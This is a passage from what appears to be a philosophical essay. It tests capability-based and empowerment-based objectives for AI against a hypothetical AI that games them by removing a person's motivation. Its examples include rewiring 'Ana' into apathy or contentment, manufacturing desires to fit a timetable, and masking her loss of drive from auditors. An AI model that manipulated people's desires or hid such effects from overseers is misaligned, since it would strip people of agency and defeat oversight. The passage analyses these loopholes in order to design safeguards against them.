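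The philosopher Iain Law, writing from experience of depression, gives another reason to doubt that only desire is missing. Smith (2013) explains in *Depression and Motivation* that ordinary tasks, such as answering an email, came to look impossible to Law. He saw the task as very hard, or himself as not up to it, rather than seeing an easy task he didn't want to do. Smith thinks even this description focuses too much on mental states. In his view, depression changes bodily feelings and capacities, and being motivated partly consists in having a body that is ready to respond to what the world offers.

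In *Why Don't You Try Harder?* (2011), Cléry-Melin, Schmidt and colleagues gave people with major depression a grip task similar to the earlier one. The patients didn't squeeze harder for larger rewards, although they felt that they were making more effort. This fits Law's description fairly well, because effort that produces no extra force would make an easy task feel hard. Arousing emotions, whether positive or negative, did make the patients squeeze harder, which suggests that they also had the strength to squeeze harder for money.

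An option-based target would treat depression differently depending on which account of depression is right. If depression only removes desires, all of Laura's options are still open. If Law is right, she may still succeed at whatever she tries, but she wrongly believes that she can't. An AI could then keep people passive by making them underestimate themselves, without removing any options. If Smith is right, some of Laura's options may be gone or less reliable, and even a measure of what she could do if she tried might fall.

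Gorman's gap offers a way to detect the loss, because the AI could compare what Laura wants to be moved by with what actually moves her. But the gap can also close without the person's motivation returning. Gorman allows that some depressed people give up and stop being distressed, and suggests that this may happen gradually, as wanting to be motivated comes to seem futile. Like contented Ana, someone who has reached that point no longer reports a problem. An AI that relied on people's distress to detect problems would raise the alarm early and then stop, although the person hadn't recovered.

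### Does using AI make people less motivated?

The AI in Ana's case changes her brain directly. Researchers have begun to test whether ordinary chatbots have milder effects on motivation.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did a professional writing or brainstorming task with or without a chatbot's help, then another task alone. The chatbot improved the first piece of work but not the second. People who went from working with it to working alone reported on average about 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) and about 20% more boredom. They also felt more in control. These are self-reports from a short study, and the drop in motivation may partly reflect the contrast between an easy task and a harder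 one.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured what people did. In their first experiment, 354 people received 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and lost it without warning for the last three. Everyone could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the second experiment, 667 people did a similar task after a skill test. The researchers added the test because weak participants in the first experiment's AI group could have passed the screening with the chatbot's help.

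| Last three problems, without AI | Had used AI | Never had AI | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: problems skipped | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Experiment 1: problems solved | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Experiment 2: problems skipped | 10% | 7% | 0.10, not significant |
| Experiment 2: problems solved | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |

Cohen's d gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. The effect on skipping was therefore small in the first experiment, and in the better-designed second one it could have been chance. Among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers, the skipping rate was 13%, significantly higher than the 7% among people who never had AI. But these participants chose to use the chatbot that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

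Skipping is also a debatable measure of motivation. Participants earned the same fee whether or not they answered, so skipping just let them finish sooner. Some may also have skipped because they had practised less and found the problems harder. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, but caution against concluding that AI lowers persistence in all tasks.

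Other studies suggest the effect depends on how people use AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that writers can become less satisfied when they play only a passive part in the early creative stages. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that working with AI can also support employees' engagement, partly by making their work feel more meaningful.

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.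 In some of these, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This definition of disempowerment nearly describes Ana's problem. Sharma and colleagues say it concerns "outcomes, not capacities", so a person can be disempowered even though she could still have acted on her own values. Her empowerment in the sense of channel capacity would be unchanged. They also found that users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so training a chatbot on such ratings might encourage this behaviour. Yet the study isn't evidence that chatbots remove people's drive. The users who kept asking for romantic scripts were pursuing a goal quite energetically. Most of the figures describe conversations with the potential to do harm, because the researchers usually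 couldn't observe what happened afterwards.

The effects Liu and colleagues found are very far from Ana's case. Their experiments lasted about 15 minutes and at most made people skip a few more fraction problems that they had no particular reason to care about. The professor lost his initiative in almost every part of his life for at least seven years. No study yet shows that AI use adds up to a loss like his, though 15-minute experiments couldn't rule out a slow effect over years.

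### Comparing what people do with and without a prompt

Neurologists recognize auto-activation deficit largely by comparing what a patient does alone with what she does when someone prompts her. The same comparison could help to detect a removed motive. An auditor would record what Ana starts by herself over several weeks, and then have a friend suggest each of her other options. These are the results one might expect:

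| Person | Without a prompt | When a friend invites her out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before the change | Rests, studies, travels, sees friends | Often goes |
| Apathetic Ana | Rests | Goes, but stops when the prompting stops |
| Contented Ana | Rests | Goes to be kind, or happily declines |
| Fixated Ana | Rests, and resists interruption | Declines, or soon leaves to rest |
| A determined medical student | Studies hard | Declines because she has an exam |
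| Someone who can't leave the house | Does what she can at home | Wants to go but can't |

The comparison separates lost ability from lost drive, which neither channel capacity nor effective empowerment can do alone. It is also a fairer measure of the determined student than effective empowerment is, because she starts things without anyone telling her to. A useful second measurement is how long an activity continues after the prompt ends, since the salesman's trouble showed most clearly there.

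The test works best for apathy. If contented Ana declines an invitation because she is happy at home, she behaves like a woman who has always preferred to stay in, so the auditor would need to know what she used to be like. In Habib's two cases, one patient's wife and the other's family and colleagues noticed the change, and neither man complained. KD's friends had told him he'd become boring. People close to Ana may therefore be better witnesses than she is, provided the AI hasn't changed them too.

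An AI could also hide the loss of drive by prompting Ana. If it woke her each morning, suggested a trip and talked her through every step to the station, she would travel, study and see her friends as often as before. The auditor would have to stop the prompts for a few weeks to find out whether she could still start anything on her own.

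## Counting motivation as part of capability

A target that counts what people would achieve if they tried gives a full score to patients like KD and the professor, who had lost their drive. The most direct fix is to change the definition so that a person has a capability only if she is also psychologically able to use it. An AI that removed Ana's drive would then have removed some of her capabilities, and its score would fall.

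Capability theorists already say something close to this. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen considers a person who, because of social conditioning, lacks the courage to choose something and perhaps the desire for it, although she would value it if she chose it. Sen thinks it would be unfair to assess her situation as if she really had that choice. His example fits apathetic Ana fairly well but contented Ana less well, because he is describing people who learn not to want what society denies them, and nobody is denying Ana anything.

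The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, includes people's internal traits in her definition of capability. *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune 2018) explains that Nussbaum's internal capabilities are a person's developed traits and abilities, including personality, emotional capacities, health and skills. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the circumstances needed to exercise it. Someone who has learned to think critically and speak in public has internal capabilities for politics, but she has the combined capability only where the law protects free speech. Apathetic Ana, by contrast, has the right circumstances but lacks an internal capability.

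Brune argues that the inner and outer parts each need a separate minimum, because they can vary independently. An AI designed to follow this rule couldn't make up for Ana's lost drive by giving her more options, as it could under Heitzig and Potham's total.

The distinction doesn't settle what counts as internal, though. Nussbaum defines internal capabilities as states sufficient for exercising a function "so far as the person herself is concerned". A person with severe apathy lacks such states. But contented Ana has everything she needs for a trip to the coast except the wish to go. If the wish were part of the capability, nobody would be capable of anything she didn't want to do, but capabilities are supposed to include things people are free to decline.

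### Austin's two-stage model

The most detailed attempt to put motivation into the capability approach comes from Austin (2018), in *Turning capabilities into functionings*. It starts from Sen's formal model, in which

b = f(c(x) | zᵢ, zₛ, zₑ)

Here x is the goods a person has, c(x) is what those goods are useful for, and b is what she manages to do or be. The z terms are conversion factors, which determine how much she gets out of the goods. If x is a bicycle, c(x) is transport. Whether it gets her to work might depend on whether she can ride (zᵢ, the individual factor), whether custom allows women to cycle (zₛ, the social factor) and whether there is a usable road (zₑ, the environmental factor). Austin calls the set of everything she could achieve given her goods and these factors her objective capability set. Austin then adds a second stage, in which the person has to choose an option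 before she can achieve it. Her choice depends on her practical reasoning, meaning her deliberation about what to do and what kind of life to lead. Austin calls practical reasoning an "activation factor". It determines which of her objective options she sees as possibilities for herself, and these make up her effective capability set.

Austin compares two school leavers, Deborah and Christine, who have equal talent and exam results. Either could go to university, take a vocational course or look for unskilled work. Deborah's parents went to university and everyone has always expected her to go too, so she applies and wins a place. Nobody Christine knows well has been to university, and her family and friends may feel that it isn't for "people like us". She takes a job in a call centre. University is in both women's objective sets, but only in Deborah's effective set. Austin adds that Deborah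 might have thought it over and taken a job at the same call centre to stay near her family and friends. She would still have been freer than Christine, because she would have chosen from a wider effective set.

Ana's objective set is {rest, study, friends, travel} on both Monday and Tuesday. If the AI's changes to her brain work like Christine's upbringing, her effective set shrinks from four options to one. The model therefore seems to capture a loss that the simple count of options missed. Heitzig and Potham's rationality parameter β can capture a similar loss, since lowering it reduces what a person is likely to attain without closing any of her options.

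Austin didn't design the filter for engineered apathy or contentment, however. It concerns upbringing and what seems possible for someone like oneself, and Austin specifies that nobody has deliberately tried to manipulate Christine's desires. Christine never formed the ambition to go to university, whereas Ana had her motives and lost them. Austin also objects to unfair differences between the social backgrounds that shape everyone's reasoning, and an AI that pacified a whole population equally would create no such difference. Applying the model to these cases is therefore an extension, and it needs a separate account of what is wrong with the AI's interference.

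### How many options does the filter leave Ana?

The answer depends on what the filter is supposed to remove, which Austin describes in three ways. In one passage, a person reasons soundly if she correctly identifies her objective options. In another, the filter lets through the options that are consistent with her values and her sense of who she is. In the formal version, practical reasoning gives each option a probability of selection, which for Christine and university was very low. The three descriptions agree about Christine but not about Ana:

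| Person | Objective options | Options she knows she has | Options that fit her values and identity | Options she is at all likely to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on Monday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Apathetic Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Contented Ana | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixated Ana, who hates her craving | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Deborah, once she has decided on the call centre | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Checking what Ana knows doesn't help, because she remembers that she can take a train. A filter based on her values detects contentment, at least if the AI has changed what she thinks is worth doing as well as what she feels like doing. But it misses apathy, since apathetic Ana still values her friends. Only a measure based on probabilities detects all three forms of removed motive, but it also counts Deborah as having only one option after she has made a careful and free decision.

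Another of Austin's claims also suggests that the effective set combines two different things. Austin says that someone whose effective set is larger than her objective set might be deluded or narcissistic. But a filter can only remove options, so the effective set could be larger only if it included whatever she believed she could do. If a designer measured people's options by their beliefs, the AI would have a reason to make them overconfident.

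Even with a satisfactory filter, an AI shouldn't score only the effective set. Once Ana's effective set had shrunk to {rest}, the AI could close her other three doors without lowering the score, as it could with Kreps's value of flexibility. A designer could avoid this by giving one point for each objective option and another for each effective one. Ana would score 8 on Monday, 5 after the change to her brain, and 2 if the AI then closed the doors.

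Scoring how well the two sets match would be worse. Austin suggests that a person whose sets are identical might have practical wisdom, but an AI could make contented Ana's sets identical by removing every option she no longer uses.

### The collapse objection

Deborah's single option in the last column is an example of a more general problem. Burchardt (2009), in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, discusses the worry that once inner obstacles count, there is no obvious place to stop. The argument can be put in three steps:

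1. If something in a person's mind keeps her from choosing an option, she doesn't have that option.
2. Whenever she makes a choice, her state of mind and her circumstances together explain why she chose that option and not another.
3. So the only option she ever had was the one she took.

If motivation counted as part of capability, a person's capability set would contain only what she actually does, and capability would be the same as functioning. Nobody could distinguish fasting from starving, because the faster's religious convictions would count as an obstacle to eating.

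The collapse would also defeat the purpose of the repair. If Ana travels on Monday because she wants to, that wish keeps her from resting, studying or seeing friends, so she has one option. On Tuesday she rests, and her score is again 1, so the AI loses nothing by changing her. Measuring how varied her days are would only bring back the problems of effective empowerment.

One of Austin's two replies is that researchers could still tell effective capabilities from achieved functionings, because capabilities are hypothetical and functionings have actually happened. This misses the point of the objection, because a set with one hypothetical option still contains only one option.

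The other reply is that the model covers only the mental states involved in practical reasoning, not everything in the mind that could affect a choice. This is more promising because it at least excludes things like a passing headache. But on Austin's account practical reasoning guides choice in general, so the restricted model still includes nearly everything behind a considered decision. When Deborah decides on the call centre, she rules out university through practical reasoning. Austin still wants university to remain in her effective set, which seems right. The filter must then keep some options that she goes on to reject through reasoning, and Austin gives no general rule for which ones.

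The restriction may also exclude too much. Apathetic Ana can reason that she ought to see her friends and that today is a good day for it, and still stay in bed. If only faults in her reasoning count, she has lost no capability. Austin's reply therefore doesn't prevent the collapse, and it leaves out apathy, one of the conditions the repair was meant to cover.

### Other places to stop

A designer who wants to keep the repair needs a rule that counts some inner obstacles and ignores others. The simplest rule would count only the options that a person recognises as available to her. Burchardt (2005), in *Incomes, Functionings and Capabilities*, considers this rule for a pair of 18-year-olds much like Austin's. Henrietta's family has gone to university for generations. Mohammed wants to join the family business and has never considered university. Burchardt rejects the rule as too drastic because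 it would also exclude learning Greek or flying a hot air balloon, which neither of them has ever thought of but both could easily do. For Ana, the rule excludes too little. She recognises all four of her options, so the rule would still count them all, however her motive to use them was removed.

Burchardt prefers to leave the capability set wide and ask separately how much a person's conditioning matters. One test is how hard it would be for the person to depart from what their upbringing led them to expect. A young person raised to become a doctor faces some social barriers to becoming a plumber, but someone from an uneducated background who might aspire to a profession faces much higher ones. Contented Ana would face almost no such barriers, since her friends would be delighted to see her, so her conditioning counts as harmless under this test.

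Another of Burchardt's tests is whether the conditioned goal will expand or shrink a person's later options. Education usually expands them, while resting all day would normally shrink them, so this test can detect all three conditions. It fails if the AI keeps Ana fit and answers her friends' messages, because her options then stay open however long she rests.

#### Obstacles the person would disown

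A more natural rule is to count an inner obstacle only if the person would rather be rid of it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1971 between an addict who wishes he didn't want his drug and one who is glad that he does. The rule prevents the collapse because, when Ana goes to the coast on Monday, her love of travel keeps her from studying that day, but she doesn't want to lose that love, so studying remains an option.

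It also gives the right result for apathetic Ana, as long as she minds being apathetic, and for a fixated Ana who hates her craving. It misses contentment entirely, and it misses a fixated Ana who is happy to crave rest. It also misses patients like KD and the police officer, who seemed largely unconcerned by what had happened to them. It would miss Christine too, if she sees nothing wrong with her belief that university isn't for people like her.

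The rule would also give an AI a bad incentive to turn apathy into something closer to contentment. Apathetic Ana has one option while she minds her condition. If the AI stops her from minding, without restoring any of her drive, the obstacle no longer counts and her score rises by three points, back to 4.

The designer could instead ask what Ana would have objected to on Monday. She would probably have objected to becoming someone who only wants to rest, so her contentment would count as a loss. But people often come to want things they would once have objected to. A committed bachelor may later be glad he married, and a rule based on his earlier attitudes would treat his love for his wife as an obstacle.

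#### What she would do in her other moods

A person's capabilities shouldn't change with their mood. When Ana gets tired each evening, she doesn't lose the option of travelling. So the designer might count an option as hers if she would take it in at least one of her normal moods. Suppose that before the change she travelled when restless, studied when curious, saw friends when sociable and rested when tired. Under this rule she had four options, whatever her mood that day.

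Her score on Tuesday depends on what the AI did. If it gave her a craving or an apathy that persists in every mood, she would rest in all four and her score would fall to 1. But if the AI only kept her in one mood, such as the pleasant tiredness of a Sunday afternoon, she would still travel if she were restless, so her score would stay at 4. The rule therefore fails to detect both contentment and a permanent low mood when the AI produces them by fixing her mood. This is the original objection in another form, with "if she were restless" in place of "if she tried".

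The designer could count only the moods Ana still has. Her score would then fall to 1 even if the AI had only held her mood constant. But the AI's changes would now determine which moods count as normal, and the AI would have a reason to give people violent mood swings, which might lead them to take up more of their options. A medical student who studies in every mood would again score 1.

#### Whether she would respond to good reasons

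The last candidate is whether the person would act differently if she had a good reason to. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a related test of moral responsibility, and they separate recognising reasons from acting on them. In apathy, Ana recognises that her friends are worth seeing but doesn't act on it. In severe fixation, she may recognise many reasons to get up, but her craving overrides them all. Both count as losses. The determined student keeps her options, because she would leave her books if a friend needed her. The collapse doesn't occur, because most people would have chosen differently given a strong enough reason.

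An auditor would have to do more than ask her to act, since patients with auto-activation deficit often responded to simple requests.

Contentment is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about where reasons come from. On one view, a person's reasons depend on what she wants, so the AI took away Ana's reason to travel when it took away her wish to, and she responds perfectly to the reasons she has left. On another view, some things are worth doing whether or not a person wants to. The beauty of the coast may give Ana a reason to go there, but presumably she is free to decline it, as many people do. If a friend fell ill and she went to the hospital, she would pass the test on either view. Contentment fails the test only if it is so deep that even a serious reason wouldn't move her, or if the designers list the ordinary pleasures that ought to move people. Such a list would give the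 AI the authority over other people's purposes that worried Berlin.

#### Using several stopping points at once

A designer may not have to pick one rule. *Constraint and Opportunity*, a study of why people in Britain were out of work, addressed a similar disagreement about which obstacles to count. It first treated all non-employment as voluntary, then added possible constraints in layers, according to how far people regard them as beyond an individual's control. As a check, it also started by treating all non-employment as involuntary, then subtracted the people who showed evidence of having chosen it.

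An AI could report Ana's options in the same way. If it counts only outside obstacles, she has four options in every condition. If it also counts inner obstacles she would disown, apathetic Ana has one option and contented Ana still has four. If it also removes options that no longer fit her values, contented Ana has one too. If it also counts everything else that influenced today's choice, she has one in every condition. A rule against lowering any of the first three figures would be harder to get around than a rule against lowering just one of them.

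The rule would also forbid many harmless things. Suppose Ana's neighbour reads a few books, thinks about her life and decides she would rather stay at home. Her figures change exactly as contented Ana's did. If an AI had recommended one of the books, it would have broken the rule. We can tell from the layers that her values have narrowed, but not whether she changed her own mind or an AI changed it for her.

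### Scoring people by whether they meet their own goals

A designer could try to avoid these disputes by letting each person set her own standard. Sen uses the term "agency goals" for the objectives people adopt for themselves, which may go beyond their own wellbeing. An AI could then score people by how far they achieve these goals, without deciding which obstacles are real. Burchardt (2009) argues that relying on agency goals repeats the problem of adaptive preferences, because deprived people may learn to aim low, just as they may learn to want little.

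The evidence comes from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in Britain in a single week of that year. Burchardt had already analysed it in the 2005 thesis, using the plans they reported at 16 and what they had achieved by 26. The teenagers' aims depended heavily on their background. In an analysis of about 5,100 of them, the odds of planning to leave education at 16 were about 2.8 times as high for those whose parents had no qualifications as for those with a graduate parent. Burchardt controlled for parents' social class, the teenagers' self-esteem and their teachers' view of their academic performance, among other things.

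The people who aimed lower were more likely to succeed. These are the results for those without a disability:

| Plan at 16 | Number of people | Only secondary qualifications or none by 26 | Higher qualification by 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at 16 | 737 | 76% | 8% |
| Stay on after 16 | 1,036 | 45% | 33% |
| Stay on after 18 | 786 | 10% | 76% |

Everyone who planned to leave at 16 met or exceeded that goal, because there was no lower category to fall into. At least a tenth of those who planned to study beyond 18 fell short. A score based on goals met would therefore rank the early leavers highest, although very few of them got a higher qualification. Similarly, teenagers with more modest job expectations were more likely to meet them. About 35% of the teenagers expected to be working in a profession in five years' time, and only 6% were doing so ten years later.

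Part of this is arithmetic, since a low target is easier to reach. The data also don't show that any particular teenager had adapted to deprivation, and some early leavers no doubt had good reasons to prefer a job. Disadvantage didn't always go with lower aims. Burchardt found that disabled teenagers had much the same aspirations as others from similar backgrounds, although they were less confident about their ability to make their way in the world. But for the argument against scoring people by their goals, it's enough that background affects what people aim for and that lower aims are easier to meet.

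On Monday Ana has several goals and will probably fail at some of them. From Tuesday her only goal is to rest, and she achieves it every day, so the share of her goals that she meets rises to 100%. An AI that maximized this share would have a reason to make her contented, whereas one that maximized the number of options she had would at least be indifferent.

Burchardt (2009) concludes that a proper assessment of freedom has to cover both the options a person had when she formed her goals and the options she has while pursuing them. Option-based targets usually measure the second set. The first set is closer to what the AI took from Ana, but even that set looks untouched if it lists only her outward options, because all four doors were open when the AI changed her mind.

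## Requiring that people actually use their options

A designer may not want to decide which inner obstacles count or whose goals to use. It would be simpler to look at what Ana actually does, so the second repair scores her functionings as well as her options. Being able to see her friends raises her score, and actually seeing them raises it further. If she stops going out, her score falls, whatever the reason.

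Sen had a good reason not to judge lives by functionings alone. A rich man who fasts for religious reasons and a poor man who is starving score the same for nourishment. An AI that scored people only on nourishment would gain equally from feeding either man, and if the rich man refused food, it would have a reason to hide some in his drinks. An AI that scored them on capabilities would bring food to the poor man and leave the rich man alone, because he could already eat if he chose to.

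But a capability score doesn't measure what the rich man does with his freedom. Sen also suggested a compromise called refined functionings, which describe both what a person does and the options she chose from. As Schokkaert explains in *The capabilities approach*, choosing A when B is available is a different refined functioning from choosing A when B isn't, so the rich man's fasting differs from the poor man's hunger because only the rich man has food available. Another version adds a separate functioning to the list, such as exercising choice about what one eats.

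The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks refined functionings are a better basis for judging lives than capabilities. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), he disputes capability theorists' frequent claim that a capability set contains at least as much information as a record of what someone achieved, because the set doesn't show which option the person took. If two people have the same options but one ends up well and the other badly, we can call them equally well off only if we hold both fully responsible for their choices. Schokkaert thinks this could be very harsh, since people often make poor decisions. Holding people fully responsible also raises the question of how long someone should bear the consequences of a mistake she made when she was young.

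Requiring people to use their options also has a practical advantage, because what Ana does is much easier to check than what she could do. Nobody can observe an option she never takes, so an AI has to infer it from a model of what would happen if she took it. Heitzig and Potham warned that such models might become inaccurate in convenient ways.

Fleurbaey's argument about responsibility is even stronger for Ana than for people who simply chose badly, because the AI made her want to rest. He would also measure much of people's freedom through achievements such as education and social relations, and Ana's social relations are getting worse.

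### Why refined functionings don't settle Ana's case

"Resting, chosen from four options" is a refined functioning. It describes Ana on an ordinary Sunday before the AI changed her and on any day afterwards equally well. The version that adds "exercising choice" does slightly better, because apathetic Ana arguably isn't exercising choice if she lies in bed all morning meaning to get up. But contented Ana is exercising choice when she considers her friend's invitation and declines it.

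The designer also has to put a value on each refined functioning. Let v(x, A) be the value of doing x when the open options are A. If v is the same for everything in A, the target again depends only on Ana's options, whatever she does. If v is higher for studying than for resting, the AI has a reason each day to get her to study. The total of these daily scores is highest when she does the top-scoring activity every day, so an AI that adds them up would have a reason to cause fixation.

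Before the change, Ana rested two or three days a week, and now she rests on all seven. A score would have to cover weeks or months to reflect this difference in the pattern of her days.

Comparing groups of people can also help. Robeyns (2017) gives a rule for this in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. If one group achieves less than another, researchers should assume it has fewer capabilities, unless there is a plausible reason its members would choose differently. Similarly, if an AI serves one of two similar towns, and people there stop going out but people in the other don't, it is reasonable to suspect that the AI is the cause.

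Other people also matter because what one person can achieve often depends on what others choose, a point the economist Kaushik Basu raised in 1987. Ana can see her friends only if they turn up. If the AI made them apathetic too, they would stay home, and even a plain count of her options would fall to three. An AI that pacified a whole town might therefore lose more on an option-based target than one that pacified only Ana. This protection is weaker if the friends are merely contented, since they might still turn up out of kindness.

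### Secure functionings

The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit want governments to offer people "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". In *Disability Among Equals*, Wolff (2004) explains that "genuine" and "secure" each correct something in Sen's view.

Taking an opportunity can require anything from stretching out a hand to a lifetime of effort. Wolff counts an opportunity as genuine only if it is reasonable to expect the person to take the necessary steps, given the burdens on her and on others. His example is an unemployed single mother who turns down a menial full-time job so that she can take her children to school. She could take the job, but many people would say it is unreasonable to expect her to.

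In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), Wolff calls the question of when people choose freely a "metaphysical swamp" and prefers to ask what we can reasonably expect of them. This avoids the dispute over whether apathetic Ana is able to visit her friends. Nobody could reasonably expect a severely apathetic woman to organize an evening out by herself, so she lacks a genuine opportunity. Contented Ana still has one, because going would be very little burden to her.

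Security means that a person can keep up a functioning over time without exceptional risk. Wolff uses Sen's example of people who gather wild honey in the forests of Bengal, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. Even those who survive are worse off because of the danger. In *On Fertile Functionings*, de-Shalit and Wolff (2013) add that people need to be free from worry about losing what they have.

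Scoring security would protect people against one way of losing motivation. Wolff says in the interview that people who face serious risks find it hard to plan, and that in extreme cases this can lead to "a type of paralysis of the will". An AI could therefore make Ana passive without touching her brain, by making her income or her home so uncertain that she stopped planning. Her security score would then fall even if she had as many options as before.

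Loss of drive can also be what de-Shalit and Wolff call a corrosive disadvantage, one that spreads to other parts of life. KD, the patient who recovered with dopamine drugs, lost his job and then failed to claim benefits. A government or an AI that followed de-Shalit and Wolff's advice would give priority to preventing such losses.

However, if Ana is content to rest, her resting is about as secure as a functioning can be. An AI that scores the security of whatever she happens to do therefore has an incentive to give her a few simple wants that it can always satisfy. To prevent this, the designer has to decide in advance which functionings matter, whether or not Ana still cares about them.

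### How paternalism spreads

Requiring everyone to achieve a list of functionings can be criticized as paternalistic. Capability theorists usually avoid this criticism by offering people a range of possible lives and letting them choose. Nussbaum allows some exceptions, in which a government may promote a functioning directly. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, sorts these exceptions into five categories, which he considers more or less unavoidable in any theory of capabilities. He argues that some may expand until direct promotion is no longer exceptional.

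Robeyns gives several reasons for promoting functionings directly. Infants can't choose whether to be well nourished, so adults have to make sure they are. Adults need some education and mental health to be able to choose at all. A child's protection from measles depends on enough other families actually getting vaccinated.

Such reasons could cover all four of Ana's options. She needs some education to judge what is worth doing, so the AI should make sure she studies. Friendships lapse if people neglect them, so the AI should make sure she sees her friends. She may have to travel now and then to stay fit and confident enough to travel, and without rest she couldn't do any of the other three.

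An AI might take this further than a government would. No official could show that staying at home this Thursday will make Ana less able to keep up her friendships next year, but an AI that predicts people well might find that nearly every such choice slightly affects her later capabilities. That would give it a reason to interfere in all of them.

Claassen says that how paternalistic the requirement is depends on how high the required levels are, how long the list is, and how far people may lose capabilities through their own choices. A low requirement would be enough to detect what happened to Ana. If the AI only had to make sure that people see a friend once a month, it would leave most of them alone, though it would still interfere with a hermit. Personal responsibility is harder to use here, because an AI that lets people lose capabilities through their own choices will also let contented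 Ana drift away from her friends, unless it recognises that her choices stem from what it did to her.

The case for requiring people to use their options is much stronger for children, including a child whom an AI has kept contented from birth. Most people think adults should make sure a child learns to read and plays with others, whatever the child says. An AI judged by those standards would lose points if the child never did either.

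### Cohen's complaint about athleticism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen supported counting functionings for a different reason. In the early 1990s he complained that Sen's notion of capability is too "athletic", because it focuses on what people achieve for themselves. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015) retells his examples. A baby benefits from being fed, and an adult benefits from a nutrient drip or from living where there is no malaria, although neither did anything to bring this about. Cohen wanted to count everything that goods do for people, whether or not they take part.

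Cohen's view supports looking at how Ana's life actually goes, but it wouldn't require her to do anything. An AI could keep her fed, healthy and safe while she rests. Cohen also valued freedom, so he wouldn't have had to approve of her life as a whole. But an AI would need a separate score for activity to detect her apathy.

Begon accepts that people can benefit passively but denies that this is a problem for the capability approach. She treats the approach as an account of what governments should provide, not as a definition of wellbeing, and she thinks governments owe people control over the central parts of their lives. She argues that even getting rid of malaria should be a democratic decision, because a government that imposes it fails to respect its citizens as people who can choose, including those who would have voted for it.

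By this standard, the AI wronged Ana by changing her brain without asking, however happy she is now. But on Begon's account of control, she hasn't clearly lost any afterwards. The account requires that a person get whichever option she chooses, without depending on anyone's favour. She must also choose without coercion, with the relevant facts, in a clear emotional state, after careful thought and without mistaken reasoning. Contented Ana could know all the facts, think carefully and still decide to stay in. The AI has arguably clouded her emotional state, but calm contentment doesn't seem like the panic or rage that usually makes people doubt a decision.

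### Manufactured motive

According to Wolff, a government can't normally guarantee functionings without extreme coercion. For example, it can't guarantee that people are well nourished unless it force-feeds them. This limits in practice how far a government can go in requiring people to use their options. An AI that can change desires doesn't have this limit, because it could make people want to eat.

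Suppose an AI must keep all four of Ana's options open, and that it maximizes her happiness plus the number of options she uses each week. It could implant a wish to study on Mondays, see friends on Wednesdays and travel on Saturdays. Ana would then have a manufactured motive, meaning a desire that somebody gave her so that she would do what the target rewards. With the same invented happiness figures as before, the results are:

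| What the AI does | Ana's happiness, out of 10 | Options used each week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with her health, work and company | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Makes her rest contentedly | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Makes her enjoy a fixed timetable | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |

Requiring use solves the problem with contentment, which now scores lower than ordinary help, but the timetable scores higher than both. As with the weight on open options, giving more weight to use doesn't help, because Ana uses all four options either way. Refined functionings give the same result, since "studying, chosen from four options" is true of Ana whether the wish to study is her own or the AI's.

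A manufactured motive is probably better for Ana than permanent rest. She stays fit, learns things and meets people who might notice that something is wrong. A defender of the repair could call this a fairly good outcome for someone controlled by an AI that rewires people. But she has no more say over what she wants than when she rested all day, and whoever writes the list of functionings now decides how she lives.

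Philosophers discussed a similar danger before anyone applied it to AI. In 2005, Serena Olsaretti defended capabilities by arguing that people benefit from a functioning only if they endorse it, and that free choice is the best way to secure endorsement. Begon objects that Olsaretti's idea of endorsement is so weak that even brainwashed or hypnotized people may meet it. If better brainwashing made people endorse the right functionings, there would be no reason to let them choose.

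Olsaretti answered that we don't know enough to identify the cases in which force would produce lasting endorsement. Begon finds this weak protection, and so does Carter (2014) in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* It would be even weaker against an AI that could rewrite Ana's desires and predict the results.

### Use as a warning sign

A designer could track what people do without rewarding the AI for it. If someone uses far fewer of her options after the AI intervenes in her life, an independent auditor would look into why.

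Suppose the auditor records Ana's main activity each day for eight weeks before the AI's intervention and eight weeks after it. One useful figure is the share of days on which she does something other than rest. Another is variety, which the auditor can calculate as

variety = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

where each p is the share of days that she spends on one activity. Variety is 4 if she divides her time equally and 1 if she always does the same thing. Like effective empowerment, it depends on what she actually does.

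| Days out of 56 | Rest | Study | Friends | Travel | Active days | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before the intervention | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 64% | 3.6 |
| Contented Ana | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11% | 1.2 |
| Ana if she were preparing for an exam | 8 | 46 | 2 | 0 | 86% | 1.4 |

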